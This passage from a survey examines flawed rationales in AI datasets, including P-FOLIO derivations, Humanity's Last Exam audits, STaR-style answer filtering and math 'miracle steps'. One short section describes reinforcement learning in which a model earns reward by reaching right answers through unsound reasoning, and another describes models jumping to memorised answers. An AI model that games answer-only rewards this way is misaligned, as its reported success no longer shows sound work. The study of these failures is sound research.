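Valentino and colleagues could check only whether a whole explanation supports its answer. *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) allows a finer check, because the people who wrote its derivations recorded the support for every step. It adds these derivations, written in English, to FOLIO, a dataset of short logic problems with premises and conclusions in both English and first-order logic. FOLIO labels each conclusion true, false or uncertain.

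The team interviewed in person and trained six annotators, all college or graduate students with a background in formal logic. For each step, an annotator wrote a conclusion, named the rule of inference and listed the one or two premises or earlier steps used. Derivations of up to five steps took five minutes on average, and longer ones took about an hour. Annotators then worked in pairs to check each other's derivations. They also had to test any unusual rule with a logic tool, because early in the project they had sometimes used invalid rules that seemed right.

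These controls are stricter than those of most datasets, but the example derivation that Yu and colleagues print swaps two citations. One premise is that the LaLaurie House is either a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building. Step D4 establishes that creepy haunted houses are not skyscrapers, and D5 establishes the same for terrifying Halloween buildings. D6 states that the house is either not a skyscraper or a terrifying Halloween building. This follows from the premise and D4, but the annotator cited D5. D7 needs D5, but the annotator cited D4. The final conclusion is still correct, and a reader following the argument could easily miss the swap.

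### Testing a derivation with a solver

Ansari and Liza looked for such errors across the dataset. One of the problems they use to explain their method includes these statements, slightly reworded here:

> **Premise 2:** Every monitor in the lab costs less than its original price.
>
> **Premise 3:** Any monitor that costs less than its original price has a resolution of 1080p.
>
> **Premise 5:** LG34 is in the lab.
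>
> **Conclusion to judge:** LG34 does not have a resolution of 1080p. (Label: false)
>
> **Step D1, from 5 and 2:** LG34 costs less than its original price.
>
> **Step D2, from D1 and 3:** LG34 has a resolution of 1080p.

FOLIO supplies formulas for the premises and the conclusion, but the steps exist only in English, so a language model, o3-mini, translates them into formulas. It is instructed to use only the terms in the problem's existing formulas and to preserve any mistake in the step, since correcting it would hide the defect. For example, it translates D1 as Discounted(LG34).

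The solver, a program called Z3, then receives the cited premises and the *opposite* of the step:

LabMonitor(LG34)

for every x, if LabMonitor(x) then Discounted(x)

not Discounted(LG34)

Z3 searches for a situation in which all three lines are true. It finds none, because the first two lines imply that LG34 is discounted, which contradicts the third. D1 therefore follows from its cited premises. If the annotator had cited only premise 2, D1 would have failed, because Z3 would have found a situation in which the remaining lines are true and LG34 is not a lab monitor.

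D2 passes in the same way. It also establishes the opposite of the stated conclusion, as the label "false" requires, so the whole derivation passes.

When a step failed, Ansari and Liza tested it again with all of the problem's original premises. They then examined by hand the steps that still failed. The 386 derivations in their sample contain 1,514 steps:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited support | 1,075 |
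| Follows from the full set of premises, but not from the cited support | 191 |
| Human reasoning error | 21 |
| Error in translating the step into logic | 11 |
| Error in FOLIO's own formulas | 7 |
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Translated, but not testable | 66 |

Z3 tested 1,305 of these steps, and 230 did not follow from their cited support. Most of those 230 had faulty citations. In one example, one premise states that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and another states that he belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The annotator concluded that some German politician belonged to both bodies, but cited only the premise about membership. The conclusion is right, but the cited premise does not establish that Schmidt was German or a politician.

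P-FOLIO's annotation schema may have encouraged such omissions. A step can cite at most two sources, so an annotator who combines three facts has to leave one out or add an intermediate step. Ansari and Liza did not test this explanation, and it does not explain the Schmidt example, where two citations would have been enough. They also did not examine all 191 cases by hand, so some may involve a faulty translation.

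The 21 human errors are more serious. One problem includes the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that the song is neither, but the premise only implies that at least one of the two claims is false. Readers know that the song isn't from the 12th century, but that fact isn't in the premises.

In a translation error, the annotator's step is sound but the formula is wrong. For example, one premise says that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program, and the annotator concluded that Wildfeed is a program. FOLIO's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property, while o3-mini treated it as the name of an individual, so Z3 could not connect the premise to the conclusion.

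FOLIO itself contains an annotation error. In one problem, Bob is a businessman in the English premise but only a business person in its formula. The annotator's step that Bob is a businessman therefore follows from the English but not from the formula.

### What the 52.3% pass rate measures

Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed every check. This rate does not measure human accuracy, because a derivation averages about four steps and fails if any tested step fails, whether the cause is a missing citation, a translation error or a faulty formula. Another 11 derivations had no failed step but did not establish the required conclusion. Human reasoning errors account for only 1.6% of the steps that Z3 tested, though the true share may be somewhat higher because 209 steps were not tested.

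A step that passes may also still contain an error. Ansari and Liza compared 50 passing steps with their translations and found 46 translations faithful. One of the other four changed the meaning in a way that could have produced a false pass. The test also does not check the rule of inference that the annotator named, so a step can pass with the wrong rule.

The sample itself is unusual, because more than half of the available derivations never reached the test:

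| Filter | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Has a human-written derivation | 871 |
| Has a true or false label | 868 |
| Its formulas are readable by the program | 763 |
| Its formulas support its label | 409 |
| Needs no repair to its brackets | 386 |

The largest loss came from 354 problems whose formulas did not support their labels. In 75 of them, the conclusion used a term that appeared in none of the premises. Another 45 used inconsistent names for the same thing. Ansari and Liza could not explain 146 of the mismatches.

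*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked FOLIO's formulas directly and also found errors, in 42.5% of the validation set's annotations. Correcting the annotations in FOLIO and a second dataset, MALLS, changed models' measured performance by up to 23 points.

By excluding these problems, Ansari and Liza avoided blaming annotators for formulas that other people had written. But the pass rate now covers only the problems with the cleanest records. The rate for all 871 derivations could be anywhere from 23%, if all 485 excluded derivations are defective, to 79%, if all of them are sound. The excluded problems may also be harder to express in logic, in which case their derivations could contain more errors than those in the sample.

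Researchers use these derivations for both scoring and training. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a model's proof followed a similar path to the human one. By this measure, 55.3% of GPT-4's own first attempts matched. Each problem has only one stored derivation, but annotators in a pilot study sometimes proved the same conclusion in different ways, so a mismatch does not always mean the model made a mistake.

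The derivations helped in training despite their defects. A small model, Llama 3 8B, answered 70.2% of FOLIO questions correctly after fine-tuning without the derivations and 76.3% after fine-tuning with them. It also improved by 2.8 to 5.9 points on three other logic datasets. These experiments do not show whether training on only the sound derivations would work better.

### Humanity's Last Exam

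P-FOLIO's problems contain all the facts needed to solve them. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, the writers also had to supply specialist knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, each with an answer and a detailed rationale. The organisers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

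The organisers wanted questions that the models of the time could not answer, and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Generally, every model they tried had to get a question wrong before human reviewers saw it. This filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 passed the filter. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the questions sent to reviewers.

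The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of each rationale. After release, the organisers ran a bug bounty that invited the public to report errors, mainly in answers and question statements. According to Scale AI's page on the benchmark, the organisers removed all errors correctly flagged before the programme ended in March 2025.

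*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 questions that remained. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, which helped identify suspicious answers. The project's own experts then decided whether to keep the item unchanged. If an item was faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the project's experts chose or combined them. The final set has 668 unchanged items, 1,143 revised ones and 689 whose correctness remains uncertain.

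The detailed results cover only the items that failed the first check. Among these, the auditors judged 65.9% of the rationales invalid in mathematics, 66.4% in biology and medicine, and 70.3% in chemistry. In physics, they judged 10.9% invalid but could not reach a verdict on 67.0%, so the lower figure does not mean that physicists wrote better rationales. In engineering and the humanities, they left about three-quarters undecided.

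Checking only the answers would have missed many of the invalid rationales. In chemistry, 70.3% of the failed items had an invalid rationale, but at most 32.7% had an answer the auditors did not accept as valid. So at least 37.6% of the failed items had a valid answer with an invalid rationale. The same calculation gives at least 25% for mathematics and for biology and medicine.

These rates do not apply to HLE as a whole. Zhai and colleagues say that a bad rationale alone did not exclude an item from the unchanged group, yet at least half of the mathematics items that failed the first check had both a valid question and a valid answer. Bad rationales were therefore probably a common reason for sending items to the second stage, which would make them more frequent in this group than in the full benchmark. The 668 items may also include some with bad rationales, since the requirement was a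 sound question and answer.

Some corrections are more convincing than others. One medical rationale placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, in the wrong part of the brainstem. This correction is straightforward because the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

Another correction concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question is what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. In the original rationale, the rate is below 1 because a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory. But the original answer is defensible if the question was meant to test experience with real hardware.

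It is also unclear which defects are most common in the rationales. Zhai and colleagues define their third type of defect as a step that contradicts established facts, and their examples fit this definition. In their results, however, they call the same type "structural incompleteness" or "Information Missing". It is the largest category in mathematics (40.1%) and in biology and medicine (45.0%), so we cannot tell from their breakdown whether false claims or omissions are the main problem.

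### Scores on the revised exam

Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. They report an average gain of 7 to 10 points, and their table shows gains from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the items with a corrected question or answer, the gains were 30 to 40 points. The models' ranking on the full set stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved slightly ahead of Qwen3-Max-Thinking after the two had been tied.

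None of this improvement came from correcting rationales, because standard HLE scoring compares only final answers. Defects would still affect a developer who trains on the rationales or uses them to score explanations, but this experiment does not measure by how much.

The higher scores also do not prove that the corrections are right. Models helped identify suspicious answers and propose new ones, so the revised key may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The auditors also work for Alibaba, some on its Qwen models, which compete on this benchmark. Their results show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0. Still, a team without a competing model should check a sample of the changes.

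None of the three audits reports a response from the people who built the datasets. HLE's organisers published their main defence of the benchmark in January 2026, before HLE-Verified appeared. They were responding to an earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The organisers' own review found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one expert disputed.

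The organisers argue that a single reviewer can miss important evidence, such as a decades-old paper, and that some questions draw on laboratory experience that outsiders cannot easily look up. They also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points are reasonable for disputed answers, and the speculative decoding question may draw on practical experience. They are a weaker defence of the rationales, because if an answer depends on unpublished experience, its rationale has to explain that experience for readers to be able to check it. The organisers plan to address errors in a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

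### Omitted support, false claims and defective records

The audits found some of the same defects, but in very different proportions:

| Audit | Omitted support | False claim or invalid inference | Defective record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentino and colleagues, about 151 explanations | 39 | 17 logical errors, and 31 with no discernible argument | Not counted |
| Ansari and Liza, 1,305 tested steps | Up to 191 | 21 | 7, and 482 problems excluded beforehand |
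| Zhai and colleagues, items that failed the first check | Unclear | Unclear | Invalid answers in 36.8% of the mathematics items |

Omitted support is the most common defect in both audits that counted it. The bean-plant explanation lacks a fact that appears nowhere in the item, so someone has to write it. In P-FOLIO, however, the missing fact is usually among the premises and only the citation is wrong, so a program could repair many of these steps by searching for a small set of premises that entails the conclusion.

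Whether an omission matters depends on how the rationale is used. An explanation can leave out the fact that a change in the environment is a way for the environment to affect a plant if its reader already knows this. An automatic checker lacks this knowledge, and a student may too. An annotation schema should therefore specify how much knowledge a rationale may assume, as EntailmentBank's guidelines do.

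A false claim is harmful in almost any use, and adding premises cannot repair it. Such errors were rare in P-FOLIO, where trained annotators only had to draw conclusions from given facts. They may be more common in HLE, whose writers had to recall or look up specialist facts and whose reviewers did not have to check those facts. Preventing the error about the eye nerve would have required a second expert in the same subject, not training in logic.

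Defective records are easy to mistake for bad reasoning. The claim that Bob is a businessman fails the solver's test although the annotator made no mistake, and a sound HLE rationale would look inconsistent beside a wrong answer key. Auditors who report only a pass rate don't separate these cases from the writer's real errors. Ansari and Liza avoided this by retesting the failed steps and reading the remaining 39, which is much less work than writing the derivations.

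## Audits of model-generated references and the answer check

Experts reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but a model can write half a million rationales, far more than experts can read. Most builders therefore rely on the answer-consistency check, which does not test the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 16% of the correct answers in a set of physics traces. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found flawed reasoning behind 26% of correct answers in mathematics.

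### The check as an algorithm

For each question, the builder's program takes three steps:

1. Prompt a model with the question, usually after a few worked examples, and sample one or more rationales that each end in an answer.
2. Extract the final answer from each text, for example by searching for an option letter.
3. Keep the rationales whose answer matches the key and discard the rest.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned this filter into a training loop. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and ten example rationales. GPT-J wrote a rationale for each of the 9,741 training questions in CommonsenseQA, and the team kept those with the right answer. They fine-tuned GPT-J on these rationales, had the improved model answer all the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

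This loop produces no training text for questions that the model keeps getting wrong. STaR's second step therefore uses answer-conditioned generation, in which the prompt marks the correct option and the model writes a rationale for it. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model writes that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout. The program applies the same check to this rationale, then deletes the hint before training, so the stored example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

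On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 68.8% with the filter alone, 72.5% with the second step added, and 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues trained it on answers without rationales.

### What a matching answer guarantees

Call a rationale sound if every step is valid and its answer is therefore right. Let a be the probability that a sampled rationale is sound, and g the probability that a flawed one still reaches the right answer. The check accepts all the sound rationales, which are a share a of the total. It also accepts a share (1 − a)g that are flawed but have the right answer. So:

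flawed share of accepted rationales = (1 − a)g / (a + (1 − a)g)

Suppose 60 of 100 rationales are sound, and the flawed ones reach the correct answer 25% of the time, as random guesses among four options would. The answer check then accepts the 60 sound rationales and, on average, 10 flawed ones, so 14% of the accepted set is flawed. If only 10 of the 100 are sound, it accepts those 10 and, on average, 22.5 flawed ones, so 69% of the accepted set is flawed.

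Passing the check multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by 1/g. When g is 0.25, the odds improve fourfold, whatever they were before. But if the model has seen the answer, almost every rationale will end with that answer, so g is close to 1 and the odds barely change. With a = 0.6 and g = 0.95, 39% of the accepted rationales are flawed, compared with 40% before the check.

Ye and colleagues use the same decomposition to analyse reinforcement learning that rewards a model for each right answer. The expected reward is a + (1 − a)g, so a model can earn more by getting the right answer more often when its reasoning is flawed (a higher g), even if it doesn't reason soundly any more often (the same a).

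A builder cannot observe a directly but can observe p, the share of samples that pass. Since p = a + (1 − a)g, it follows that a = (p − g)/(1 − g). This gives a rough estimate for STaR's first round. Before any training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of CommonsenseQA's development questions correctly when it wrote rationales. Zelikman and colleagues note that guessing among the five options gives about 20%, and that simple heuristics such as word similarity give about 30%. The share of accepted rationales that were flawed was 43% if g was 0.2 and 74% if g was 0.3. Training on the accepted rationales still improved the model.

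The formula assumes, among other things, that the answer key is right and that sound reasoning always ends in an answer the program can match. If the key is wrong, the check rejects every sound rationale and accepts only flawed ones. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against the second assumption when physicians annotated 200 traces about 40 rare diagnostic cases. It reports a "reasoning-to-output mismatch" of 68.6%, in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. An answer check would discard all of these traces. Discarding some of them may be right, since a trace can mention a diagnosis without arguing for it.

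The formula also uses a single value of a for every question. Suppose half the questions are easy (a = 0.9) and half are hard (a = 0.1), with g = 0.25 for both. If the builder samples one rationale per question, 20% of the accepted ones are flawed. If the builder keeps sampling until each question has one accepted rationale, the hard questions make up half the dataset instead of about a quarter, and the flawed share rises to 36%. Even a question the model never answers soundly has a 90% chance of producing an accepted rationale within eight attempts.

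Zelikman and colleagues saw a related problem when they tried to enlarge their dataset by sampling more often and more randomly. They got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse.

### Flawed solutions in mathematics

Answers in the AIME, a US mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. The answer check can still pass flawed reasoning on such problems, because some errors do not change the answer and a model may have memorized the answer.

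In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators read model solutions step by step. The solutions came from general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and covered 100 problems from the MATH benchmark, 90 from the AIME and 100 from olympiads. Annotators marked a solution as a false positive if it reached the right answer but skipped essential reasoning or contained a logical, calculation or conceptual error.

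Wang and colleagues give the rates only in charts, but the trends are clear. For the largest Qwen model, the share of right answers with flawed solutions rose with the difficulty of the problems. On the AIME, this share was higher for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sampling up to 256 solutions and choosing the best with a reward model did not eliminate these flawed solutions. The share was even higher when a problem counted as solved if any attempt had the right answer, which is also how builders fill a dataset by repeated sampling.

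In one AIME solution, the Llama model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes". None of the steps contains a calculation, but the solution ends with the correct answer, 245. A Qwen model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

Wang and colleagues count the second solution as a false positive, although their rules let annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer. Whether such a solution counts as flawed therefore depends partly on the annotator.

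Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the flaws in more detail. Four annotators examined a 4-billion-parameter model's right answers to problems from four competition-style benchmarks. The model had been rewarded only for its final answers. The annotators discarded five problems, mostly because they could not judge the solutions with confidence.

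| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
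| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. An author can repair a neglected precondition by adding a line, for example stating that x is not zero, but a miracle step leaves out the argument itself, so someone would have to write it.

One solution contains several of these flaws. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then tries the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks this pair only for n = 1. In its "verification", it confuses applying f twice with squaring and reaches an equation that the pair does not satisfy, but still concludes that the pair is the only solution. An answer check would accept this text because the final answer is correct.

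To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws.

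Mang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many answers during its original training and jumped to them when its derivation failed. The high overall figures support this, though partial knowledge of a problem could also narrow down the possible answers. The gap between 83% and 63% is weaker evidence because, if it rests on the 21 miracle steps in the table, it could plausibly be due to chance.

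They also tested stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had sometimes answered correctly, but only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them (14%) with flawed reasoning. Reasoning was also flawed in 8 of 27 right answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These models date from 2025, and the selection favoured questions that invite shortcuts, so the rates do not apply to current models or to ordinary questions.

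The 26% rate from Ye and colleagues comes from a less selective sample of 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Claude, rather than people, judged the reasoning. In one of their examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, and one is counterfeit. The solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unsupported. The final answer, two weighings, is still correct.

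### Science, medicine and law

Multiple-choice questions make the right answer much easier to guess. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps in a model's reasoning feed into later ones. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a model could write the wrong structure for a molecule and still choose the right option. Errors like this led to a right answer more often on GPQA than on the AIME.

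More than 80% of the erroneous steps in the traces of two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek R1, were not used to reach a final answer. The false start in the jar trace is one such error. An auditor would call that trace flawed if they counted every false sentence, but sound if they counted only errors that the answer depends on.

It is less clear how often an error that feeds into the answer still leads to a right one, because the estimate depends on which model labels the steps. With one model, 3.7% of the errors fed into a right answer and 7.0% into a wrong one, so about 35% of the errors that fed into an answer led to a right one. With another model, the figures were 9.2% and 1.1%, which makes the share about 89%.

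The physics audit in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives the most complete counts. It labels 237 traces separately for whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning contains an error. Physicists labelled 174 of them. In the final standard, 130 traces have a right answer and no reasoning error, 24 have a right answer but a reasoning error, and 83 have a wrong answer. If every wrong answer involved flawed reasoning, a is 130/237 (55%) and g is 24/107 (22%), close to the values in the first worked example above. Of the 154 traces with right answers, 24 (15.6%) have flawed reasoning. Given the sample size, the true rate is plausibly between 11% and 22%.

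In medicine, *From Scores to Steps* (2025) re-examines MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical values from a patient's record. The original scoring accepts any number within a wide tolerance. This raises g, because a wrong formula or a misread value can still give a result that is close enough. In one case, a model made up several details and still reached the correct value. Zhou and colleagues also report a medical question that a model answered correctly through flawed reasoning.

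Reviews of legal reasoning also need to separate errors in the premises from errors in the conclusion. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), annotators treat every step before the last as a premise and label its errors first. They then judge the conclusion in light of any errors in the premises. This order should make them less likely to excuse a bad premise because the conclusion is right. The guidelines also encourage annotators to try solving the legal question themselves.

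A label can also be correct when its rationale does not support it. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains generated labels and rationales about long real-world conversations. A model not used to build the dataset audited all 1,533 items and flagged 395 (25.8%) as having rationales that did not justify the recorded label. The most common error was describing something as absent from the conversation when it was there.

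People then read 119 of the items that the auditing model had not flagged and found no faulty labels or references, which puts the rate of such missed defects below roughly 2.5%. This bound does not show how accurately the model judged the rationales.

### When the model has seen the answer

Supplying the correct answer helps only if it improves the model's reasoning, not just its final answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* with four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one test, each model looked for faulty steps in 600 existing solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The team compared each model's results on three categories of error. Eleven of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the other showed a negligible one.

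In the other test, the models wrote rationales for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and an automatic tool called ROSCOE scored them. Seeing the answer made no consistent difference on two datasets. On CosmosQA, a reading test, scores rose for all four models. Ling and colleagues attribute this to ROSCOE comparing the rationales with a text that contains the correct option, which the models repeat once they have seen it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores fell for all four. Most of these changes were only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

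Ling and colleagues conclude that flaws come from the structure of the reasoning, not from uncertainty about the answer, but their evidence is indirect. The first test measures how well models detect errors in reasoning, not how well they write it, and ROSCOE's automatic scores can miss an invalid inference in fluent text. The tests also include questions the models could answer unaided, while STaR gives hints only for questions the model got wrong. Still, if giving models the answers raises the pass rate without making their reasoning sounder, the answer check loses most of its value.

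The effect is weaker when the answer must be calculated. On simple addition, Zelikman and colleagues found that faulty working usually led to a wrong result, though less reliably when the model had seen the answer. On GSM8K, the second step supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. A weak model can easily justify "grocery cart" after seeing it, but may be unable to make several calculations end in a given number.

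Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, used answer-conditioned generation to produce more than 500,000 traces in English, Italian and Spanish. They gave Qwen3-32B a medical exam question, its options, relevant Wikipedia passages and the correct answer, and instructed it to explore the options before reaching a conclusion. Each trace therefore begins with a "search for potential reasoning traces", even though the model had already been given the answer. A model given a full expert solution can take similar shortcuts.

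The answer check discarded fewer than 5% of these traces, which Ferrazzi and colleagues take as a sign that their method usually leads to correct answers. But a 95% pass rate is compatible with very different levels of trace quality. Suppose every sound trace passes. If 90% of the traces are sound and half of the flawed ones pass, the pass rate is 95% and about 5% of the accepted traces are flawed. If only 60% are sound and seven-eighths of the flawed ones pass, the pass rate is the same, but about 37% of the accepted traces are flawed.

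The study also included a review by 11 doctors. First, two doctors looked at 20 questions that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had answered wrongly after fine-tuning on the traces. They used these to write three review questions: whether the text takes the useful details in the question into account, whether it contains mistakes in medical knowledge, and whether it contains logical mistakes. The 11 doctors then applied the review questions to 75 further examples, each reviewed by one doctor.

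Ferrazzi and colleagues introduce this as an evaluation of their generated traces, but they describe the procedure as an error analysis of the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. It therefore shows more about what a model learned from the traces than about how many stored traces are sound. With only one doctor per example, it also cannot show how often doctors would disagree.

One case shows why the questions about knowledge and logic are useful. A patient has a psoriasis-like rash, inflamed joints, red eyes and erosions on the penis after a risky sexual contact. The correct answer is Reiter's syndrome, a reactive arthritis. The model rejected it with the false claim that it does not typically cause such a rash or erosions, which are both recognised features. The answer check would catch this example because the model chose syphilis, but would miss the same false claim in a trace that ended with the right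 option.

### Stronger checks

A builder can keep only the questions on which most samples agree with the key. With g = 0.25, a question with a 90% pass rate has a = 0.87, and only about 4% of its accepted rationales are flawed. However, this filter discards the hard questions. The estimate also fails if the model has memorised the answer, because g is then high and the samples agree whatever their reasoning. For questions without a key, Zelikman and colleagues suggest using the majority answer instead, but this would also accept any mistake that most samples share.

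Ling and colleagues compare the steps as well as the answers. Their system, CRAFT, samples five traces, removes steps whose wording is unusual, and has the model write a new trace based on the connections that several traces support. It was more accurate than twelve other methods in seven of eight comparisons. But Ling and colleagues acknowledge that it can amplify an error that many traces share. It may also remove a correct step that appears in only one trace.

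Step verifiers, which score each step of a solution, do test the reasoning. Ye and colleagues ranked solutions with right answers mainly by average step score and discarded the lower half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. By their figures, the filter cuts the flawed share from 26% to 18% but also discards about 44% of the sound solutions. An average can hide a serious error, since a 20-step solution with one step scored 0 and the rest 1 still averages 0.95. Ye and colleagues add that verifiers often misjudge unusual solutions to hard problems, which are the ones that most need checking.

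A second model can review the whole solution. Wang and colleagues tested this on 453 solutions that people had already judged, and neither GPT-4o nor the open models they tried found the flaws reliably. Current models are much stronger, but their verdicts still need to be compared with experts'. In *From Scores to Steps*, which made this comparison on 46 questions, a model's verdicts matched experts' on 97.8% of final answers but only 78.3% of the values taken from patients' records. A reviewing model that misread a record in the same way as the model that wrote the solution would approve the mistake.

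*Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses a jury of several models. On AIME 2026 problems, the jury flagged an average of 2.31 fatal defects per trace with a wrong answer and 0.17 per trace with a right one, so at most 17% of the traces with right answers have a fatal flag. Flags are more common on traces with wrong answers, but the answer check already identifies those traces. The flags' value for a dataset depends on whether they are accurate on traces with right answers. A jury can also miss errors that all its members would make.

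Mang and colleagues give the judge a rubric for each problem, which makes it harder to skip the difficult part of a proof. Training a model on rewards from these rubrics cut miracle steps by 71%. A judge with a rubric can still miss a flaw that the rubric's author did not anticipate, or penalise a valid method that the rubric does not cover.

Expert spot checks can catch all of these flaws, but only in the rationales the experts read. If they find no errors in n randomly chosen rationales, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That is 4% for a sample of 75, and it takes about 300 error-free rationales to show that the rate is below 1%. Experts find it easier to detect an error than to locate it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. A builder with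 a limited budget can learn more by sampling extra rationales from the questions with the lowest pass rates, where accepted rationales are most likely to be flawed.

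## Blind comparisons and studies with readers

An expert checking a rationale for errors reads it differently from someone trying to understand an answer, so several research teams have had readers choose between rationales, rate them, or answer questions with their help. The results depend heavily on who wrote the human rationales. A model's rationales may do better than a hurried crowd worker's but worse than a doctor's, or than the model's own drafts after a doctor has edited them.

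### GPT-3 against crowd workers

In 2021, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with those in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI, using 250 test questions from each dataset. A crowd worker saw a question, its correct answer and two explanations, then chose the better one or called a tie. Three workers judged each pair.

The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer too, because in pilot studies they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it defended. The experiment therefore tests how well GPT-3 justifies a known answer, not whether it can find the correct answer.

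Wiegreffe and colleagues first used crowd-written explanations from the same dataset as the examples in GPT-3's prompt. They then replaced these with explanations they had carefully written themselves. Finally, they had GPT-3 write five explanations per question and used a filter to pick one.

| Dataset | How GPT-3's explanation was produced | Crowd preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
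| CoS-E | Crowd-written examples | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers' examples | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| CoS-E | Researchers' examples and filter | 2.9% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| ECQA | Crowd-written examples | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples and filter | 19.9% | 10.0% | 70.1% |
| e-SNLI | Crowd-written examples | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
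| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples and filter | 49.9% | 6.9% | 43.2% |

Beating CoS-E means little, since most of its explanations add nothing to the question. GPT-3 clearly lost to the better datasets when its examples were written by crowd workers. Changing only the examples brought it level with ECQA. GPT-3 also copied faults from its examples. When given CoS-E explanations, it reproduced their recurring phrase "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling. Its better results with the new examples were therefore partly due to the skill of the people who wrote them.

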